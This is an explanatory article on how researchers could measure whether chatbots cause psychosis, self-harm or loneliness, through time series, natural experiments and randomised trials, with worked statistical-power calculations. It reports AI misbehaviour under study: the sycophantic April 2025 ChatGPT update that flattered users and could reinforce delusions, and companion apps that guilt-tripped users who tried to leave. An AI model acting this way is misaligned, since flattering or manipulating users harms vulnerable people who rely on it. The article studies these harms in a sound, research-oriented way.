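The Human Line reports are often cited as evidence about timing. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a month and year for when the harm began, and most of those dates were in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this pattern might just reflect growing use, but they also mention the April update and a feature OpenAI introduced that month that let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. A chatbot with access to earlier delusional conversations may be more likely to build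 on them, and quarterly figures can't separate the effect of memory from that of sycophancy.

The survey's dates alone could produce much of the cluster. People submitted the forms between August 2025 and early February 2026. If they typically did so about four months after the harm began, most onsets would fall between April and October 2025 regardless of what OpenAI did. The four-month delay is a guess, though it matches the median duration of symptoms in the reports that gave a duration. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, so a typical user used other versions for many more days than the April one.

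Press coverage also began at about the right time to create a cluster of reported cases. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, which warns of the dangers of AI, traces the coverage from a *Rolling Stone* article in May 2025 through several *Futurism* articles in June to a long *New York Times* article in August. The page notes that the articles mostly describe different people, so journalists weren't simply repeating one story. This is evidence that there were many cases to find, but not that cases had become more common.

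Østergaard, from the Danish records study, warned in a 2023 article that chatbots might cause delusions. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, monthly views of the article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300, and he received a wave of emails from users and their families. He links this to the April update but says researchers urgently need to test the idea. Page views measure interest in AI psychosis, and the update increased that interest by getting into the news. Publicity could have produced a rise in reports starting in April even if the update made nobody ill.

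The number of users was also growing fast. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites 800 million in October. If the risk per user stayed constant, that growth alone would raise the number of cases by 60% in six months.

### Twenty-four of 28 cases

Vanderbilt recorded 24 of its 28 cases of AI psychosis after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues observe that this timing coincides with documented sycophancy in the model.

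The search covered about 17 months before the launch and 23 months after it, so if cases had been equally common throughout, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the launch. The actual number was 24, but growth in the number of ChatGPT users could explain the difference. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT had five times as many users on average in the later period, about 24 cases would be expected after the launch even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than the models before it.

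Clinicians were also more alert to AI psychosis by then. Only 15 of the 28 records named ChatGPT, so some of the patients may never have used GPT-4o. The researchers divided the cases at the model's launch, so the figure of 24 can't be used to assess the effect of the update a year later.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, found a change at the same date when they analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 in the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about attachment to it both began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch. Their monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the update.

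The posts don't measure harm, since many people who wrote about therapy were grateful for it. The method also allowed a trend to change direction only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a gradual rise would appear as a change at a nearby release even if something else had caused it. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, but their results suggest that emotional use of ChatGPT was already increasing before April 2025. Any study of the update would have to allow for that increase.

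### Interrupted time series

The usual way to allow for an existing trend is an interrupted time series. Researchers count cases at regular intervals, estimate the trend before a change, and extend it to predict what would have happened without the change. In its simplest form, the model is

cases in week t = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where a is the starting level, b is the weekly trend, and T is the week of the change. D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The estimate of c is the immediate jump in cases, and d is the change in the trend.

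In an invented example, a group of hospitals admits 200 patients with psychosis in the first week of a study and two more each week after that. A new model comes out at the start of week 11 and has no effect on admissions. Admissions average 209 a week over the first ten weeks and 229 over the next ten, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show a rise of nearly 10%. An interrupted time series would correctly estimate both c and d as zero.

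The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. A change in how doctors record cases would look like a change in how many people fall ill. A control series can help. For the April update, researchers could count crises among people who used only other companies' chatbots, since the news coverage would have reached them but the update would not have.

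### The 3,100 cases needed

Even with a perfect model of the trend, researchers would need a large number of cases to detect a plausible effect. For example, if 10% of a population uses the assistant and an update raises their risk by half, the total number of cases rises by 5% (0.1 × 0.5).

The number of cases also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number, E. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual level of significance, the rise has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. So

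0.05E = 2.8√E, and E = (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 3,100

This assumes that researchers know E exactly. If they estimate E from an equally long period before the update, chance affects both counts, so they need about 6,300 expected cases in each period.

First episodes of psychosis usually occur at a rate of about 25 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a region of 1.4 million, about the size of the Danish one, would have 350 a year, or about three in any three days. The region would take about nine years to reach 3,100 cases. The next table shows what researchers could detect with larger counts, assuming they know the baseline exactly and every case appears within the three days.

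| What researchers count | Expected in three days | Share exposed | Smallest detectable rise in the count | Smallest detectable rise in users' risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episodes of psychosis in the United States | 700 | 10% | 11% | 106% |
| Suicides in the United States | 400 | 10% | 14% | 140% |
| ChatGPT users whose messages show signs of psychosis or mania | 150,000 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

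The first two rows use the invented figure of 10% for the share exposed. The United States has no complete national count of first episodes of psychosis. Even with one, researchers could detect an effect only if the update had more than doubled its users' risk.

Detecting an effect is even harder in practice because people who become ill don't all reach a hospital the same weekend. If the update added 5% to three days' worth of cases, and those extra patients arrived evenly over the next 60 days, admissions over that period would be only 0.25% higher than expected. Detecting that increase would require about 1.25 million expected cases, but the United States has about 14,000 first episodes in 60 days.

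Admissions also vary with holidays, staffing and the weather. If these factors add variation with a standard deviation of 3% of the total in a typical period, on top of chance, then a 5% rise is less than two standard deviations, and having more cases would not make it reliably detectable. A longer series or a good control series would help, but a change that lasts three days leaves only one short period to examine.

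A commenter on Transformer's roundup of AI psychosis stories said that reports of emergency visits for mental health in the United States had stayed flat, and took this as a sign that people who were going to have a breakdown anyway were now having it while talking to AI. Flat figures are evidence against a very large effect. But American hospitals treat millions of mental health emergencies a year, so a few thousand extra cases of psychosis would not be noticeable in the total.

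### What the logs could show

ChatGPT's own logs cover only users, and the dates are exact, so the effect isn't diluted or delayed in the same way. The 150,000 in the table is three-sevenths of the weekly figure we get by applying OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07% a week to 500 million users. With numbers that large, random variation matters little.

A rise in signs of illness would still be hard to interpret, because a more flattering model might change what people type without making them ill. A system that scored both sides of the conversation could also show a rise only because the chatbot's replies were worse. Researchers would do better to score only the users' messages and to check whether any rise lasted after the old model came back. A rise that disappeared within hours would probably reflect what people were willing to type, but illness would be a more likely explanation if the same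 users were still awake at three in the morning two weeks later.

With access to the logs and linked medical records, researchers could also follow people for longer. They could compare everyone who had a long personal conversation with ChatGPT on the weekend of 26 April with people who had one two weeks earlier (the weekend in between was Easter, so it would make a poor comparison). The groups should be similar, except that only the first used the sycophantic version. Researchers could then compare hospital admissions over the next three months, with separate results for people with and without an earlier diagnosis. People who had long conversations on both weekends would have to be handled separately.

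No published analysis has isolated the effect of the April update on psychosis, self-harm or suicide. The closest in method is an interrupted time series by Do and colleagues, which studied 19 changes to companion chatbots and used forums about films, mental health and Alexa as controls. The April update is on their longer list of 30 changes, but they published average effects rather than separate estimates. They also used a single starting date and a 14-day follow-up for each change, and did not model rollbacks separately. OpenAI reversed the April update within about four days, so most of the follow-up would fall after the rollback.

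### Better natural experiments

Companies often change their chatbots, and some changes last longer than a weekend or affect only some users, so the comparison researchers can make depends on the change.

| Change | What it compares | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | New model with old | Users still waiting for the new model |
| Company A/B test | New model with old | Users randomly assigned to the old model |
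| Outage | Use with no use, or with another chatbot | The same users at the same hours in other weeks |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, April 2023 | Use with no use | People in France and Spain |
| Character.AI's limits on minors, late 2025 | Unlimited use with limited use, then with no open-ended chat | Users aged 18 and 19 |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | GPT-4o with newer models | Users who had already switched |

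OpenAI rolled back the update for free users overnight and for paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). That gap is too short for a useful comparison, and people who pay for ChatGPT probably differ from those who don't. The comparison would be much better if a company randomly chose who received an update first and then waited a month before giving it to everyone else.

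Companies already do something similar in A/B tests, which give a new version to a random sample of users. OpenAI ran one before the April update but judged the results by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and later concluded that it had lacked the right signals. A sycophantic model may do well on these measures because people enjoy agreement.

OpenAI could also have counted signs of a crisis. Suppose 0.07% of users on the old model show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and the new model raises that by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test would need about 112,000 people in each group, fewer than one in 2,000 of ChatGPT's users at the time. Detecting a difference in hospital admissions or suicides would take far more people and a longer test. OpenAI may have old test data that could answer part of the question, but Raicu quotes Steven Adler's warning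 that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

An outage cuts off all users of the chatbot, whatever their health. It usually lasts only hours, so it could reveal an immediate effect, such as a change in the number of people texting a crisis line, but not psychosis that develops slowly. Users can also switch to a different chatbot. If more people contact the crisis line during an outage, ChatGPT may normally be helping them, or it may have made them dependent on it.

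Italy's block lasted longer. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to it at the end of March 2023. Italy would normally have around 1,100 first episodes of psychosis in that time, enough to detect a change of about 8%. But if 3% of Italians had been using ChatGPT and it raised their risk by half, the block would have reduced the total by only 1.5%. Some users also got round the block, and the 2023 chatbot was an earlier model without the later memory feature.

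In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. Researchers could compare how self-harm changed before and after November among 17-year-old users, who lost access to open-ended chat, and 18-year-old users, who are otherwise much alike but kept it. They would need to know which teenagers had used the app, since most never did, and to account for users who lied about their age or moved to a rival app.

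Losing a companion can itself be distressing, as it was with Replika in 2023, and this complicates any study of a removal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it brought the old model back. Dai and colleagues found 1,332 posts from the following week that complained about the new version, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these posts involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI had estimated that companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for only 1.9% of all messages.

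GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026 has the same difficulty, and by then the people still using it had chosen to keep it. They may have been more attached or more vulnerable than those who had switched, so researchers would need to compare changes within each group rather than the groups' overall rates. Even if GPT-4o had been harming them, its removal could make them worse at first and better later. Across the changes that Do and colleagues studied, the odds of stress in users' posts jumped at first, then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. A two-week study of GPT-4o's last users might therefore record mostly grief, while a year-long study could show whether they became healthier.

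Over a year, however, the newer models would change too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)* reports that Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and would relax those restrictions in most cases. Researchers would need to know when each change was made and which users it reached to know which models they were comparing.

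## Randomised trials of companion and general chatbots

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who uses which chatbot, so they don't need a company to change its product at a useful time, as they would in a natural experiment. Lonely or unwell people end up in each group in roughly equal numbers, even if nobody has measured their loneliness or health. If few people drop out, a later difference between the groups must come from the chatbot or from chance. This avoids the confounding that affected the surveys and the Reddit study of Replika users.

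### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. In all, 155 people finished, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group.

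The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with a questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. That could mean Replika made people keener to see their friends, or that it left them needier. Replika also didn't seem especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing.

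A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The trial is reasonable evidence that ten minutes a day with Replika has no large effect on the average adult's social life, but it provides little evidence about the effects of four hours a night.

Participants who saw Replika as more human, crediting it with feelings or consciousness, also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. People who wanted company at the start were more likely to see it as human, though lonelier people were not. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that a desire for connection leads people to treat a chatbot as human, and that this makes its effects carry over into their dealings with other people. But the trial did not randomise how human Replika seemed, so people who enjoyed the conversations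 might have both found it more human and rated it as more helpful. Seeing it as human also had no clear link with scores on the social health questionnaire.

### The 31 vulnerable participants

Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether Replika affected vulnerable people more. They used an algorithm to sort the 78 chatbot users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a non-vulnerable group of 47, based on their answers on the first day about mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The vulnerable group did not report a significantly larger effect on their relationships (p = 0.40; chance alone would produce a gap at least this big 40% of the time).

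This is weak evidence that vulnerability makes no difference. Participants rated the chatbot's influence on their relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), but the researchers used the distance from the neutral score of 4. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable person by two points and helped everyone else by two points, both groups would have scored 2. The question also asked participants to judge what the chatbot had changed, although they couldn't know how the three weeks would have gone without it. And with 31 people in one group and 47 in the other, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

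A more basic problem is that comparing vulnerable people with others within the chatbot group doesn't measure effect modification, which is the difference between two effects. Each effect is a comparison with people who didn't get the chatbot. The invented figures below show the average change in a loneliness score over three weeks, where a minus sign means people became less lonely.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
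|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | −2 | −2 |
| Word-game group | −6 | −2 |
| Effect of the chatbot | +4 | 0 |

The chatbot left vulnerable people four points lonelier than they would have been and had no effect on the rest. Vulnerable people who played word games improved by six points, perhaps because some of them had joined the trial at an unusually lonely time. Both kinds of people in the chatbot group changed by the same amount, so a researcher who looked only at that group would wrongly conclude that vulnerability didn't matter. Researchers use an interaction test to check whether the difference between the two effects, here 4 − 0, is larger than chance would produce.

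Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a chatbot with improvement it didn't cause. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot study in which people with worse symptoms at the start had larger predicted improvements. The study had no control group, and people who join when they feel worst tend to improve anyway, so the pattern doesn't show that the chatbot helped them more.

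Guingrich and Graziano also split the word-game group in the same way and again found no significant difference. Their results therefore give no sign of effect modification, but two separate non-significant results are not an interaction test, and they did not report one. Such a test would have had low statistical power. If about 31 of the word-game players were also vulnerable, the chatbot's effects on vulnerable and non-vulnerable participants would have had to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Even when the subgroups are equal in size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

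### Nine ways to use ChatGPT

The best-known trial of a general chatbot, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed four weeks with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to type to ChatGPT, speak to a version with a neutral voice or speak to one with an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked, which made nine groups in all. Everyone was asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

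Random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of voice and conversation topic. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used a voice version seemed at first to do better than those who typed, though this advantage shrank among heavy users.

The findings on heavy use attracted the most attention. Among the 981 participants, those who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, though the associations were small. Participants chose how much to use it beyond five minutes a day, so this comparison was not randomised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra use had no effect.

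Even the comparison of voice with text is no longer fully randomised once researchers look at heavy users separately. If the engaging voice led contented people to chat for longer, while only unhappy people typed for an hour, the heavy users in the two groups would differ in how contented they were to begin with, even though the groups as a whole were alike. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign the number of minutes each person spends chatting.

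Participants with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. These traits may help identify people who need monitoring, but the results can't show that ChatGPT affected such people more, because every group used it. People who attach themselves strongly to others might have had a lonelier month even without ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues could validly test whether the difference between voice and text was larger for such people, because they assigned participants to voice or text at random.

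The lack of a group without a chatbot also makes it unclear whether using one caused the slight average fall in loneliness over the month.

### Making a chatbot friendlier

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial started with fewer people, 2,028 British adults, but kept about 90% of them to the end. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to a version and to a topic, either their emotional life or British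 politics.

The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This null result is much more informative than the Replika trial's because it rules out even a small average effect.

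The average result does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If the friendlier versions made one person in fifty worse by one standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval. The researchers measured depression and anxiety before the trial, so they could calculate effects separately for people who started out unwell, but the main paper reports only averages for the health outcomes.

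Kirk and colleagues looked for a minority with a worrying pattern, in which people came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder at parting from it. They report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. However, 23% of all participants showed the pattern. It describes the direction of two trends in their ratings over a month, and nobody has shown that it leads to illness.

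People who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers also ran a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the chatbot. Compared with this group, people who discussed emotions had about the same emotional health and those who discussed politics had better emotional health. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help more than they did harm, although people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

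### Trials that found benefits

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app with a chatbot that suggests exercises such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. Over six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings, greater resilience and a stronger sense of belonging. The difference in positive feelings at the end was 0.33 standard deviations. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

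Loneliness fell faster in the Flourish group, but it also fell among students on the waiting list as they settled into the term. Without that control group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole improvement. The MIT–OpenAI trial lacks this comparison.

The students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so the students given Flourish may have benefited partly because they expected to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. Those who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

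Cachia and colleagues tested whether the app's effect depended on students' mental health at the start, a test not reported for the larger trials. They found no significant difference after correcting for multiple tests. If half the students counted as vulnerable, a simple comparison in a trial of this size could reliably detect a gap between the app's effects on vulnerable and other students only if the gap were at least about half a standard deviation. That is larger than the app's whole effect on positive feelings. So the app might help vulnerable students much less than others, or much more, without the trial detecting it. Students also used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and its makers designed it to send them back to other people.

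At least one mental health trial has tried to compare a general chatbot with no chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a feasibility study that tested ChatGPT and an AI therapy app against a control group. Many participants dropped out, and the researchers couldn't track how long people spent talking to either chatbot.

### If nobody had come to harm

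The MIT–OpenAI trial did not include psychosis, self-harm or suicide among its four main outcomes, so it did not show that these harms were absent. Even if the researchers had checked and found no cases among the 981 participants, the trial could not have ruled out a low rate of harm.

If each person's risk over the four weeks is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)⁹⁸¹. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so seeing no cases would be compatible with any risk up to roughly that level. The limit is close to 3 divided by the number of people, a shortcut called the rule of three. A risk of 0.3% in four weeks is about 4% in a year. Vulnerable heavy users in the worked example have a yearly risk of 3%, so the trial could have seen no cases even if every participant had been at that risk.

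The limit for psychosis is weaker still. At the usual rate of 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, 981 people would have an average of 0.02 cases in four weeks. If ChatGPT made psychosis fifty times as common, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no cases.

The limit also applies only to people who finished the trial, and 1,558 of those who enrolled did not. Someone who became psychotic in the second week would probably stop filling in questionnaires. To count such harms, researchers would have to find out what happened to everyone who left, for example from hospital records.

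### How many people a trial would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two risks, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of significance, each group in a trial needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The first row of the table shows what it takes to detect a doubling of a very rare harm, and the others use the invented risks from the worked example.

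| Risk without the exposure | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 0.1% (not vulnerable) | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 2% (vulnerable) | 3% | 3,800 |

A year-long trial of vulnerable people would therefore need about 7,600 participants in all. The cohort study described earlier needed 11,000 to detect the same effect because only a fifth of its participants became heavy users, whereas a trial can randomly assign half of its participants to each group. If the trial lasted only four weeks, participants' risks would be about a thirteenth as large, and each group would need 51,000 people instead of about 3,800.

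A trial with 470,000 ordinary users is possible, because that is fewer than one in 2,500 of the 1.2 billion people who were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. OpenAI could run it as an A/B test, but would need medical records to find out what happened to the participants. For other researchers, the only practical way to study serious harm in a trial is to enroll people already at high risk.

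### Leaving out the people at risk

Trials usually exclude the people most likely to come to harm. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a pilot on a psychiatric ward in which patients used an AI system under supervision without any incidents. The pilot excluded high-risk patients, such as those who were actively psychotic, so its result is reassuring about the patients who took part but can't be extended to those at higher risk.

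Researchers have good reasons to be cautious about enrolling vulnerable people in trials. A person in a psychotic episode may not be able to give informed consent, and a researcher who assigns somebody to a chatbot shares responsibility for what follows. But vulnerable people who are excluded from trials can still use chatbots, whether or not anyone has tested the products on people like them, and with nobody watching for harm. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT.

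Some researchers have begun to include people with symptoms. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial that gave 322 adults with raised levels of anxiety or depression an AI therapy app and 218 others like them a digital workbook, and counted adverse events in both groups. But finding no cases of a serious harm among 322 app users would rule out only a rate above about 0.9%. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a wellness chatbot called Sona, recruited people with at least mild symptoms in its second phase because too few others would mention suicide to test how well the system detected it.

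Such studies need staff on call. In the mental wellness pilot mentioned above, 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required them to contact the participant. This monitoring protects participants, but a chatbot may be safer when a clinician reads the alerts than when nobody does, so a supervised trial could underestimate the harm of ordinary use.

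### Trials that vulnerable people could join

Ethics committees generally accept random assignment when experts are unsure which option is better and nobody gets a worse option than they would have had outside the trial. Assigning people with psychosis to hours of conversation with a flattering chatbot meets neither condition. Offering half of existing users something that might be safer, while the rest carry on as before, can meet both. An independent committee would monitor the results and stop the trial if either group did clearly worse.

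Each of these trials would answer a different version of the question "compared with what?"

| What half the participants would get | What the trial would estimate |
|---|---|
| Better safeguards | Harm from the present product that a safer one would avoid |
| A less sycophantic model | Harm due to the chatbot's agreeableness, for the same person with the same worries |
| Help to cut down | Harm from continued heavy use, compared with whatever people do instead |
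| Regular contact with a person | Harm from relying on a chatbot when human company is on offer |

Safeguards are the easiest to test, because companies change them all the time. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. A trial could compare a chatbot that gives the usual hotline number with one that helps the user write to a friend or connects them to a counsellor. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, to respond to users who tried to leave. A company could switch this off for a random half of its users and measure whether they slept more than the other half.

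The Oxford trial comes close to testing sycophancy. On a separate set of questions, Kirk and colleagues found that the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the friendliest, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. So people with friendlier versions probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A trial for people prone to delusions would have to keep warmth constant and vary only how readily the chatbot endorsed their beliefs.

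De Freitas describes a study that offers a small clue about the effect of human contact. Texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped, and it isn't clear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Participants were also given someone to text. Many lonely users have nobody, so someone would have to provide that contact as a service.

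Trials that offer heavy users help cutting down come closest to measuring how much heavy use adds to harm. Researchers would have to compare everyone offered help, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone not offered it, because the people who succeed in cutting down may have been doing better already. Including people who don't cut down makes the measured effect smaller and harder to detect. If vulnerable heavy users have a 3% yearly risk of harm and cutting down would lower it to 2%, but only half of those offered help manage it, the average risk in that group falls to 2.5%. Each group would then need about 16,800 people instead of 3,800.

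A trial needs far fewer patients when the harm is common, as relapse is after a first psychotic episode. Suppose 30% of patients who use chatbots relapse within a year of leaving hospital, and a programme to reduce their use would lower this to 24%. A trial would need about 860 patients in each group to detect the difference. The European cannabis study recruited 901 patients in all, so this trial would need a similar network of hospitals but about twice as many patients. It would also show if patients who gave up their chatbot were lonelier and relapsed more often.
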